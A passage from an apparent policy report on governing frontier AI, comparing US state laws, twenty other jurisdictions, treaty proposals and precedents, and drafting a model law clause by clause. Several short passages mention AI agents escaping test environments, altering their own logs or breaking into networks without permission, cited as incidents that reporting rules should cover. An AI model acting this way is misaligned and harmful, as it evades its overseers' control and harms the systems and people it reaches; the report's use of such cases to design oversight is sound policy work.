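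Connecticut has gone less far. According to Tam, its law focuses on companies' internal channels for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers. Connecticut and Virginia have both enacted a scheme for independent organisations that verify AI systems, according to CSIS. A draft federal bill published in June 2026 includes a similar scheme and the core duties of the state laws, but it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

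Drafters have defined the models or developers they want to cover in very different ways:

| Text | What it covers |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Models trained with over 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of at least $100 million |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill | Models over 10^26 operations whose developer has at least $500 million in annual revenue |
| Michigan bill | Models that cost over $5 million in computing, if the developer spent over $100 million on models in the past year |
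| EU AI Act, strictest tier | Models from 10^25 operations, or smaller ones that the EU's AI Office designates |
| Center for AI Policy bill | General-purpose systems whose developer spends at least $1 billion on training |

The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models a law covers. Epoch AI, a research group cited by CSIS, estimated that in May 2026 three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and about 15 more with between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's strictest tier covered about 18 models, while California's law covered only the top three, all from OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic and Google had probably trained models that large too, but outsiders could not estimate how much computing their newest models took. This is a good reason for a law to require developers to declare it.

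The Michigan bill's $5 million figure seems to have been a response to DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model with a reported cost of about $6 million. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tried to cover such models by referring to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Legislators later removed that provision. CSIS points out that another technique could have produced equally capable small models that the act would not have covered.

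#### What made the California text easy to copy

CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once the governor had signed it, legislators elsewhere had a text that had survived industry opposition, and they soon brought their own bills closer to it. In this case, the enacted statute was a more useful template than the Center for AI Policy's model bill, which had been available since April 2025 but had not been shown to survive such opposition.

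The content was also easy for companies to accept, because leading developers already published safety frameworks. Anthropic had also proposed its own disclosure rules for legislators to use. CSIS doubts that the EU exported its approach to the states, arguing that similar companies, academics and campaigners took part in all these processes at about the same time. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. This overlap does not show how much legislators took from shared advisers and how much from one another's bills.

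Demanding provisions have spread much less. All three frontier laws require developers to publish a safety framework, but only Illinois requires an outside audit. None requires a developer to be able to shut its model down, and New York dropped its ban on deploying the riskiest models. This fits the earlier prediction that duties to provide information would spread more easily than powers to stop a launch, but for a slightly different reason. CSIS attributes the lost provisions mainly to industry opposition, not to states' fear of losing developers to one another. A national parliament considering an international model law would face the same objections from the same companies.

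New York and Illinois followed California within about nine months, which is fast compared with most treaties but slow compared with the uniform act on electronic transactions. Congress had given states a reason to adopt that act, whereas the federal government is now threatening to override state AI laws. Few states host a frontier developer, and some legislatures may see little point in repeating what California already requires of the same companies.

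### What twenty other jurisdictions have adopted

The American laws apply in the country where most of the leading developers are based. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines jurisdictions with no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. It counts a jurisdiction as having none if no company headquartered there had trained a model above SB 53's threshold, so Britain qualifies even though Google DeepMind is based in London.

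Five researchers searched official legal sources in June and July 2026 for provisions in four areas:

- assessing risks to whole sectors or to society
- evaluating models, or verifying claims about them
- banning particular uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

An instrument qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, or if it addressed risks specific to such systems. The team left out military and national security rules, court decisions and most voluntary industry commitments. It recorded that a jurisdiction had no rules in an area only after completing a predefined search and showing the results to an outside expert. The gaps it reports are therefore more credible than blanks in an ordinary list of AI policies.

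Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and 11 had provisions in all four. But only five had more than one provision in every area, and only 22% of provisions were legally binding. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Most definitions were in guidance and strategy documents, where a vague or poorly drafted definition does little harm. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

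Schwab and colleagues describe this as agreement on form without agreement on force. Governments have responded to general-purpose AI mostly through existing institutions, and four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than the technology. A bank might have to report a serious failure caused by an AI system to its financial regulator, while the company that trained the underlying model had no duty to tell anyone. Prohibitions targeted uses of AI nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so officials usually have to wait for misuse before they can act.

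The percentages depend partly on how the team counted provisions and which jurisdictions it included. It normally counted each section of a law or policy as one provision, so a country with one strict statutory section and nine sections of guidance would score 10%, however effective the statute was. France, Germany and the EU appear separately, although the AI Act applies in all three. The team also chose jurisdictions partly for their influence and for the languages its members could read, so a random sample of countries would probably contain fewer rules.

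The lack of binding duties on developers is harder to dismiss, because the team looked for them specifically. It suggests that counting the countries with "AI rules" would greatly overstate how many could make a frontier company do anything. It also means that a model law could still add a lot. These governments have already chosen many of the same subjects and often have bodies that could receive a report or run a test, but almost all of their evaluation bodies lack the power to act on what they find.

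Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can fill many of these gaps at home before agreeing internationally on which capabilities to ban. That seems right for incident reporting, since a government can require reports from any company that sells AI in its market. The argument is less convincing for dangerous work during training, which happens in countries these governments do not control. Some of these governments are still prepared to ask for more than the American states have. The study finds that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample.

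## When a treaty is needed, and how to combine it with a model law

Kenya can pass a law requiring companies that sell AI there to report incidents, but it can't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia without the host government's consent. If that government consents by treaty, other governments can hold it to that commitment.

### What parallel laws leave out

Suppose the United States and China both enact the same limit on training runs. Two years later, the United States suspects that a Chinese ministry has licensed a run well above it. Because neither state has promised the other anything, China can decline to explain, no inspector has a right to enter, and no outside body can decide who is right. Under the two laws, the United States' only strong response is to suspend its own, which ends the arrangement.

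A treaty can give Washington options before that point by obliging Beijing to answer within days, admit inspectors, accept a joint body's finding and give notice before withdrawing. Governments sometimes break such promises, but as Wagman argues, restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

Some shared institutions, such as the Financial Action Task Force, work without a treaty. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen's *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* proposed five parts of an international system for AI, including an observatory and a set of tools for certifying that organisations meet standards. It concluded that only one part, a body with limited powers to enforce global standards, would require a treaty. This division is sensible, and it keeps the treaty short.

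### A cap on training runs

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 treaty articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

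The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would both have to be at the site. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations. The parties would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods could let developers get more capable models from the same amount of computing.

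To make the cap enforceable, the draft controls chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity perform about 10^22 operations in a week, so a developer using the largest unmonitored cluster allowed would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations.

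Parties could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of approval. Scher and colleagues took this idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention but changed the voting rule. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. In the AI draft, the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The draft has other checks, including asylum for whistleblowers, but the veto is a serious flaw in a treaty written for two countries that distrust each other.

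A model law could keep the draft's cap, since any parliament can ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but it could not keep the checks. An American statute cannot give American inspectors a right to enter a Chinese data centre. The parties also could not keep their thresholds aligned, because each regulator would choose its own number and date. Under the draft, the head of a joint technical body can change the cap immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days. The draft also has parties accept in advance that others may sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb a facility that is building superintelligence, and promise not to retaliate. No parliament could usefully enact that alone, and it is hard to picture many governments signing it.

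The treaty would still need national statutes, because it requires each party to empower a domestic agency and punish forbidden research. A model law could supply the wording for those statutes.

### Getting out again

Limits on AI would delay medicines and economic growth as well as dangers, so governments will want to know when the limits end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. Where they address the end of obligations, they mainly deal with a state that wants to leave before the goal has been met.

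Finke compares several possible conditions for lifting the limits and finds that the easiest to check are often the least informative. Everyone can see when a fixed date arrives, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and developers can spend the final year preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the risk better, though a government might reject its view. Requiring a period without AI incidents would give anyone who wanted to keep the limits a reason to stage an incident.

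The recommended agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government that wants to resume training would therefore have a reason to disagree and wait. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide instead, which would reduce the problem but might put off the states left out.

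The two drafts differ on how much notice a departing state should give. Finke proposes four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members can respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, during which the departing state would surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The longer period seems better for a treaty between the two leading powers, because a state that already has the data centres could use a four-month notice period to prepare a training run and start it on the day it left. Even so, a state determined to leave may refuse to disable anything. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

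A model law could copy the five-year term as an expiry date. But two parliaments would then decide separately whether conditions were safe enough, and either could repeal its law sooner. The law might require a minister to give other countries four months' notice of any repeal, but a later parliament could normally repeal that clause too.

### Oversight without a ban

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found wide support for regulating models above a computing threshold. But the proposed thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold difference, which reflects a large disagreement about which models are dangerous.

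They recommend a "conditional" treaty, under which development above the threshold may continue if it passes inspection. Government AI safety institutes would test models during development, and accredited auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much each one uses. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models.

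Much of this would work as a model law. A national regulator can order audits, question cloud companies and stop a developer in its own territory. But a model law would not reassure other countries. Each institute would be judging its own country's most valuable companies, and a British finding that a Chinese model was too dangerous would have no legal effect in China. Other countries would also have no way of knowing whether anyone had tested a military model.

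The treaty version needs more work on how to handle disputes. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests cannot certify that a model is safe, but they do not say what happens if two institutes interpret the same results differently. Such disagreements would happen often, because billions of dollars would depend on whether there is a pause.

### A broad treaty with protocols to follow

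A framework convention sets out aims and general duties and creates a standing conference of its parties, who then negotiate detailed protocols. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas think this may be the most workable form for AI. They want a new convention, open to all states, because the Council of Europe's convention contains little about the most advanced models. The new convention would contain precise duties where governments already agree and vaguer ones elsewhere. To keep the later negotiations from drifting, it would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines.

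The main attraction of a treaty is that states can trade commitments on one subject for benefits on another. Countries with frontier developers could get safety commitments from everyone else, and poorer countries could get access to the technology. A model law cannot bind states to such a bargain. If Kenya enacted strict safety rules, nothing would oblige the United States to share computing power in return. The enacting states would also have no obligation to meet again and negotiate the next part of the bargain.

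Villalobos and Maas also report the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's strong objection that states usually choose a framework because they cannot agree on the details, so the protocols are likely to be slow and difficult as well.

### Are treaties too slow, weak and rigid?

The record of treaties is more mixed than critics say. They argue that treaties take years, contain little, lose the states that matter most and go out of date.

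| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Wait | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of nuclear accidents | September 1986 | October 1986 | 1 month | Both joined |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | September 1987 | January 1989 | 15 months | Both joined |
| Chemical weapons | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4 years | Both joined |
| Nuclear test ban | September 1996 | Not yet | 30 years so far | Both signed, neither ratified |
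| Landmines | December 1997 | March 1999 | 15 months | Neither joined |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | July 1998 | July 2002 | 4 years | Neither joined |

These treaties are famous, so they are not a fair sample, and the waits don't include the time spent negotiating. Talks on chemical weapons had gone on for more than a decade before 1993. Still, the landmine ban moved quickly, partly because its supporters went ahead without the United States, China and Russia, which would make no sense for a limit on frontier training. Five European parties left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

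The nuclear test ban treaty shows the opposite danger. Its drafters wanted to include every country with nuclear technology, so they required 44 named states to ratify it before it could enter into force, which gave each of them a veto. But governments can start monitoring before a treaty binds anyone. The treaty's preparatory commission built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests from 2006 to 2017.

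#### What the Montreal Protocol got right

The Montreal Protocol began with fairly weak obligations. Industrial countries had to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals that destroy ozone, by the end of the 1990s. But the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the new limits bind every party without another ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding a new group of chemicals still requires an amendment that each state must ratify.

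Other provisions of the Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile. Parties had to stop trading CFCs with non-parties, while developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover the cost. Every UN member has now joined.

AI is harder to govern by treaty than CFCs. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, but a government that expects advanced AI to decide a contest with its rival has no substitute for it. Cheating on CFCs also leaves evidence in the air, which other countries can measure. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and a year later data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

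The protocol's method of tightening limits would nevertheless be essential for AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a treaty with a cap of 10^24 took seven years from first study to entry into force, about as long as the Council of Europe's convention has already taken. By then, a run at the cap could produce a model that would take about 2,000 times as much computing today. A treaty with the number fixed in its main text would be useless by the time it took effect. A model law would have the same problem in every country that enacted it, unless it referred to a number that someone could update.

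#### The states that matter most

Good drafting cannot make the United States and China ratify a treaty. In 2024 an American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side treated the subject as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing regards any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Yet later that year the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

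In May 2026 another expert told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers had almost no interest in formal talks with China on AI governance. By late September the two presidents had agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks this may be close to the most that the relationship allows. His view is the best argument against making a treaty the first step, but it is a much weaker argument against drafting one, given how far both governments moved in five months.

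### Four ways to combine binding and non-binding texts

#### A treaty, followed by model statutes

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to make violations of the ban a crime under national law, and the organisation that runs its inspections offers them model clauses. Many parties were still slow to pass the necessary laws. The United States ratified the convention days before it entered into force in April 1997, but Congress did not pass an implementing act until 1998, and American companies did not file their declarations until 2000. Two decades after entry into force, only about six in ten parties had laws covering all the main requirements.

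The Chemical Weapons Convention has done well overall. In 2023 inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also requires national measures, and the non-profit VERTIC later drafted a sample statute for it. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after ratifying it. Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin eventually admitted to a violation. States negotiated an inspection protocol for six years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The comparison with chemical weapons is rough, because chemical stockpiles are easier to find than a biological laboratory, but better model statutes would not have exposed the Soviet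 programme.

The Rome Statute gives states a reason to legislate. The International Criminal Court takes a case only if the national courts are unwilling or unable to deal with it, so a country with a good law of its own keeps control of its cases. The Commonwealth produced a model law for this purpose in the mid-2000s and revised it in 2011. An AI treaty could likewise send international inspectors only where the national regulator had not done its own checks. However, the court has no general power over countries that have not joined, including the United States, China, Russia and India.

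In all these cases the treaty came first and the statutes followed. For frontier AI it would be better to start with the statutes. If countries already had similar laws, the treaty could simply oblige them to keep those laws in force and let others check. Starting with model laws would also help with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but cannot join UN treaties. Its legislature could enact a model law without any government having to recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

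#### A framework, followed by protocols

The Montreal Protocol followed its framework treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, by less than three years, and the two entered into force four months apart. Agreements under other frameworks took far longer, according to figures from Villalobos and Maas. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The two main biodiversity protocols took ten and 21 years.

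The ozone and climate treaties took the same form, so form cannot explain why their results differed. Two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Ozone negotiators also had to deal with only a small industry, while climate negotiators faced almost every user of coal, oil and gas. Frontier AI has few producers, as the ozone-depleting industry did, but their potential losses are closer to those of oil producers.

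#### A non-binding text that later becomes binding

Wallach and colleagues recommend soft law partly because it lets states try out a commitment before formalising it, and they mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The UN adopted the declaration in 1948 and two binding covenants based on it in 1966. The covenants entered into force in 1976, 28 years after the declaration. The United States has ratified only the covenant on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

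States agreed on a treaty about nuclear accidents much faster. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published guidelines on telling other countries about accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union admitted it only after Sweden had detected the radiation. By September states had adopted a convention on early notification. It needed only three states to enter into force, which it did in October. The Soviet Union joined that year, China in 1987 and the United States in 1988.

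The guidelines gave the negotiators a text to start from, but the accident was what made governments want a treaty. The duty they accepted is quite loose, because the country where an accident happens judges whether a release could affect another country's safety.

#### A private code, backed by a treaty

Sports federations and governments founded the World Anti-Doping Agency in 1999. Its common code, adopted in March 2003, took effect in January 2004. Governments could not sign a code that a private foundation had written for sports bodies, but the system needed their customs officers, police and money. UNESCO therefore adopted a treaty in October 2005 that commits governments to the code's principles. The treaty entered into force in February 2007, and almost every country has joined.

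The UNESCO anti-doping convention appends the World Anti-Doping Code for information only, but its list of banned drugs is a binding annex. When the World Anti-Doping Agency changes the list, governments have 45 days to object, and the change takes effect unless two-thirds of them do. A government can still opt out of a change. This procedure would suit a list of dangerous AI capabilities, or the tests for them.

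The system did not prevent state cheating. Russian officials helped athletes evade tests for years after Russia ratified the treaty, until whistleblowers exposed them. The United States withheld its 2024 contribution in a dispute over how the agency had handled the cases of 23 Chinese swimmers. The United States and China would probably have similar disputes over an AI inspectorate.

The accord that American companies signed in September could be the start of such a code for AI. Chinese developers would have to help write the next version, because Beijing is unlikely to back rules that six American companies drew up with President Trump.

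### An order of steps for frontier AI

These precedents are a reason to start with national laws and to test inspection before anyone promises to limit training. Scher and colleagues sketch a similar path, which they call hypothetical, that starts with a joint declaration, moves to confidential disclosures and trial verification, and ends with a full treaty. The order below puts the model law first and ties each step to an event.

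| Step | Instrument | Event that should start it |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents, declare large training runs, protect model weights | National laws based on a model law | None, because each country gains from acting alone |
| Warn other countries of dangerous incidents | Political agreement, beginning with the United States and China | Both have a reporting duty in force at home |
| Try out inspections | Voluntary visits to a few data centres | A year of warnings without a serious leak |
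| Create an inspectorate and oblige states to keep their laws | Short treaty | Successful trials, or an incident that changes leaders' minds |
| Limit training | Annex to the treaty and matching national laws | An agreed warning sign, once enough host states have ratified |
| Relax or end the limits | Joint decision of the parties | Agreed safety conditions, with a review after five years at the latest |

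The United States and China have a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but they have not finished the domestic reporting rules that should come first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments first need rules that make major companies report serious incidents, and then a threshold for telling the other side. They still have no public definition of an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* contrasts this with the Cold War hotline, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

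The threshold will determine how often anyone uses the channel. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent accessing computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into an American database and damaged nothing would meet the first threshold but probably not the second. The lower threshold is better for a new channel, because regular warnings about minor incidents would show whether the channel works before an emergency occurs.

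Inspection trials must produce results that both governments will believe. A host could run ten jobs in a data centre, some of them secretly training a new model, and see whether foreign inspectors can identify those without copying code or weights. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the range of issues on which the two countries can cooperate. If the trials failed, governments would learn that a training limit was not yet enforceable before they relied on it.

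The treaty should have different starting conditions for its inspectorate and its training limits. The inspectorate could begin after a few ratifications, like the convention on nuclear accidents. The limits should take effect only once the states with most of the AI computing capacity have joined. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the substances it controlled. The United States could meet a two-thirds condition alone, because it has about 75% of AI computing capacity to China's 15%. Only a condition above 85% would require both countries. Either could then block the limits, as in the nuclear test ban, but not delay inspections.

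An accident could change this order. Governments adopted a treaty within five months of the Chernobyl explosion, and after a comparable AI disaster they might want training limits before anyone had tested an inspection. They should therefore draft the treaty before most of them are ready to sign it, and put the limits in an annex that they can correct later. Without a disaster, governments might go no further than incident warnings for years. The national laws would still produce reports and protect model weights, but both countries would remain free to train any model they liked.

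## Drafting a model law for frontier AI, clause by clause

The 13 clauses below are an exercise, and no government or organisation has proposed them. Clauses 1 to 8 are the core, which contains the minimum conditions. Clauses 9 to 13 are an optional Part Two, with its own name and list of adopters. Square brackets mark what each legislature fills in, and some brackets limit what it can choose.

### Who wrote the proposals

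Most of the substance comes from current American proposals, written by people with a stake in the outcome. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. The law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

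Anthropic would have to obey such a law but could also gain from it, because newcomers would have to meet standards that suit Anthropic. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn this accusation. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and pointed out that those concerns had not delayed Anthropic's stock market flotation. Others find the November outline too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

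A drafter can use a company's proposal after checking which parts are vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's 2026 proposal specified the pre-emption of state laws far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. Pre-emption would help OpenAI immediately, while the vague parts would determine its obligations.

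ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* offers a useful checklist. ARI, short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group that sets six minimum conditions for a federal law:

- Developers do not set the safety standards alone.
- The standards are mandatory, and government has the final say over them.
- Models pass a substantive evaluation before release.
- A clear procedure exists for stopping a dangerous deployment.
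- Someone independent verifies that developers comply.
- Federal law overrides state law only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

ARI was about to publish its own proposal based on these conditions, so the checklist isn't neutral. The core below meets the first two conditions, and a country would need Part Two to meet the next three. The sixth concerns federations.

The core is weaker than ARI would accept because the host states have to be willing to enact it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects broad support in the new US Congress for making companies secure their model weights, and sees signs of broad support for incident reporting and whistleblower protection. All three are in the core. Support would have to be very broad, because President Trump could veto a bill and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

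### Scope and thresholds

> **Clause 1.** This Act applies to a developer that trains, uses or sells its own general-purpose model in [State], if training the model took more than [a number no higher than 10^26] operations. The Authority may lower this number and may designate smaller models that are equally capable.

The EU's and California's thresholds would both fall within the bracket, but California's law would still not satisfy the clause because it exempts developers with low revenue. Under that exemption, a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing could train a very dangerous model.

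Legislators have disagreed about who should be able to change a law's scope. The EU's AI Office can bring a smaller model into scope directly by designating it. CSIS describes an abandoned California provision under which the attorney general would have reported on risky smaller developers, but the legislature would have had to pass another law to cover them. Instead, California's Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations starting in 2027, which the legislature doesn't have to follow.

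Clause 1 lets the Authority lower the compute threshold on its own, but raising it requires an amendment. Companies will press to raise the threshold, even though technical progress is a reason to lower it. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, two years after the law passed, a developer could use about 10^25 operations to do what had previously taken 10^26.

The clause could fail if developers count only their own share of the training. Suppose a company takes an existing model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and trains it further with another 4 × 10^25. Neither run crosses the 10^26 threshold, but the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. The guide to enactment should tell regulators to add the two.

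### Training and internal use

> **Clause 2.** These duties begin when large-scale training begins, even if nobody outside the developer ever uses the model. Training takes place both where staff direct it and where the chips run. The developer, and any company that supplies it with computing in [State], must notify the Authority [30] days before the training begins.

The notice from computing suppliers has a weak precedent. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made suppliers check and control their customers, and according to CSIS, EU legislators never seriously considered such duties for the AI Act. Clause 2 requires only a notice, which is a much lighter duty. A developer could avoid it by splitting a run among several suppliers, none of which sees enough to report, so the developer has to give notice as well. The developer could also describe the first weeks of a large run as an experiment,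 so the guide should define the start of a run by the computing reserved for it.

#### Does the EU AI Act cover in-house models?

Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that its developer uses only in-house. Article 2 covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. A system here means one or more models together with the software, tools and permissions that let them act.

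Under the EU AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so an in-house coding agent in Paris seems to qualify. The model inside the agent is harder to classify, because the developer has not offered it to anyone. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds the most persuasive answer in Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, which treats a model as being on the market when its developer builds it into the developer's own system and puts that system into service. A model needs such a system to do much useful work, so on this reading the Act covers most of the in-house models that matter.

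However, the same recital exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the same exemption. If the agent in Paris wrote most of the code for its developer's next commercial model, the Commission could argue that the agent was essential to the product, and the developer could reply that its engineers could have written the code themselves.

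The Act also exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because the preamble treats research aimed at a product separately. Another exemption covers research and testing before a system goes into service. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, reads the exemptions more broadly than Pistillo and concludes that internal research models and tests before release generally fall outside the Act. On that reading, the Act might not cover an agent's escape from a test environment.

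The European Commission's guidelines leave the doubt in place. They date the start of a model's life from its large pre-training run, according to the news site PPC Land, but this extends the duties back to that point only if the Act covers the model at all. The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission plans to follow them when it enforces the rules, which it has had the power to do since August 2026. The Act may also not apply to a company in California that uses its model only there, unless someone uses the model's output in the EU.

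California's SB 53 is clearer. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Internal use can begin long before release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public could use it.

### Duties on the developer

> **Clause 3.** Before large-scale training, and again before first using the model in-house, the developer must assess the model's risks using the Authority's published method. The developer must give the Authority the result and any other assessment on which it based its decision.

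Amodei's outline calls for assessments at both of these points, covering security, monitoring and alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended). The American state laws already require risk assessments, but ARI objects that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

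A company can also write an assessment mainly for the regulator. The AI blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept its own separate safety policy. The second sentence of Clause 3 is meant to prevent this, but it will not work if managers make the real decision in a meeting and write nothing down.

> **Clause 4.** The developer must report a serious incident to the Authority within [no more than 72] hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. An incident can be serious even if it happened during a test and caused no damage.

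New York's deadlines would conform, but the longer ones in California and Illinois would not. The EU's code of practice has four deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other harm. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the developer would have to work out which category applied before it knew its deadline. A Michigan bill lets developers decide whether to report at all.

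This clause is most likely to fail because of the word "serious". If drafters borrowed the state laws' high threshold for a catastrophe, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July would not have counted. Leaving the word undefined might bring the Authority thousands of trivial reports. The guide could give examples of what counts, such as an agent that leaves its test environment or alters its own logs.

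> **Clause 5.** The developer must protect unpublished model weights, and the systems that hold them, to the standard the Authority sets. Outsiders must test that protection every year.

All the frameworks CSIS compared require security measures except Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal. By June 2026, however, Anthropic wanted the law to cover model weights and training infrastructure, according to Quartz (2026). Wiblin thinks the Chinese government is quite possibly already stealing weights from American companies, which would help explain the support in Congress.

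The clause stops applying once a developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, and no later order can recall the copies. A ban on publishing would drive open-weight developers away from the law. Caputo and colleagues suggest offering them free evaluations and safety certificates instead, which would help if the evaluations came before publication.

> **Clause 6.** Nobody may punish a worker or contractor who, in good faith, reports a serious risk or a breach of this Act to the Authority of any enacting state.

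SB 1047 would have covered contractors, and SB 53 details how developers must tell employees about their rights. The phrase "any enacting state" goes further than these bills. It would protect a technician at a data centre in one country who warned the regulator in the developer's home country. Some governments might treat that warning as leaking a state secret. If the phrase kept a host state from enacting the core, drafters could limit the protection to domestic reports.

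### The authority and its reviews

> **Clause 7.** The Authority may demand documents, enter premises and fine a developer up to [at least 3]% of its worldwide annual revenue. [State] must give the Authority the technical staff and secure facilities to do this.

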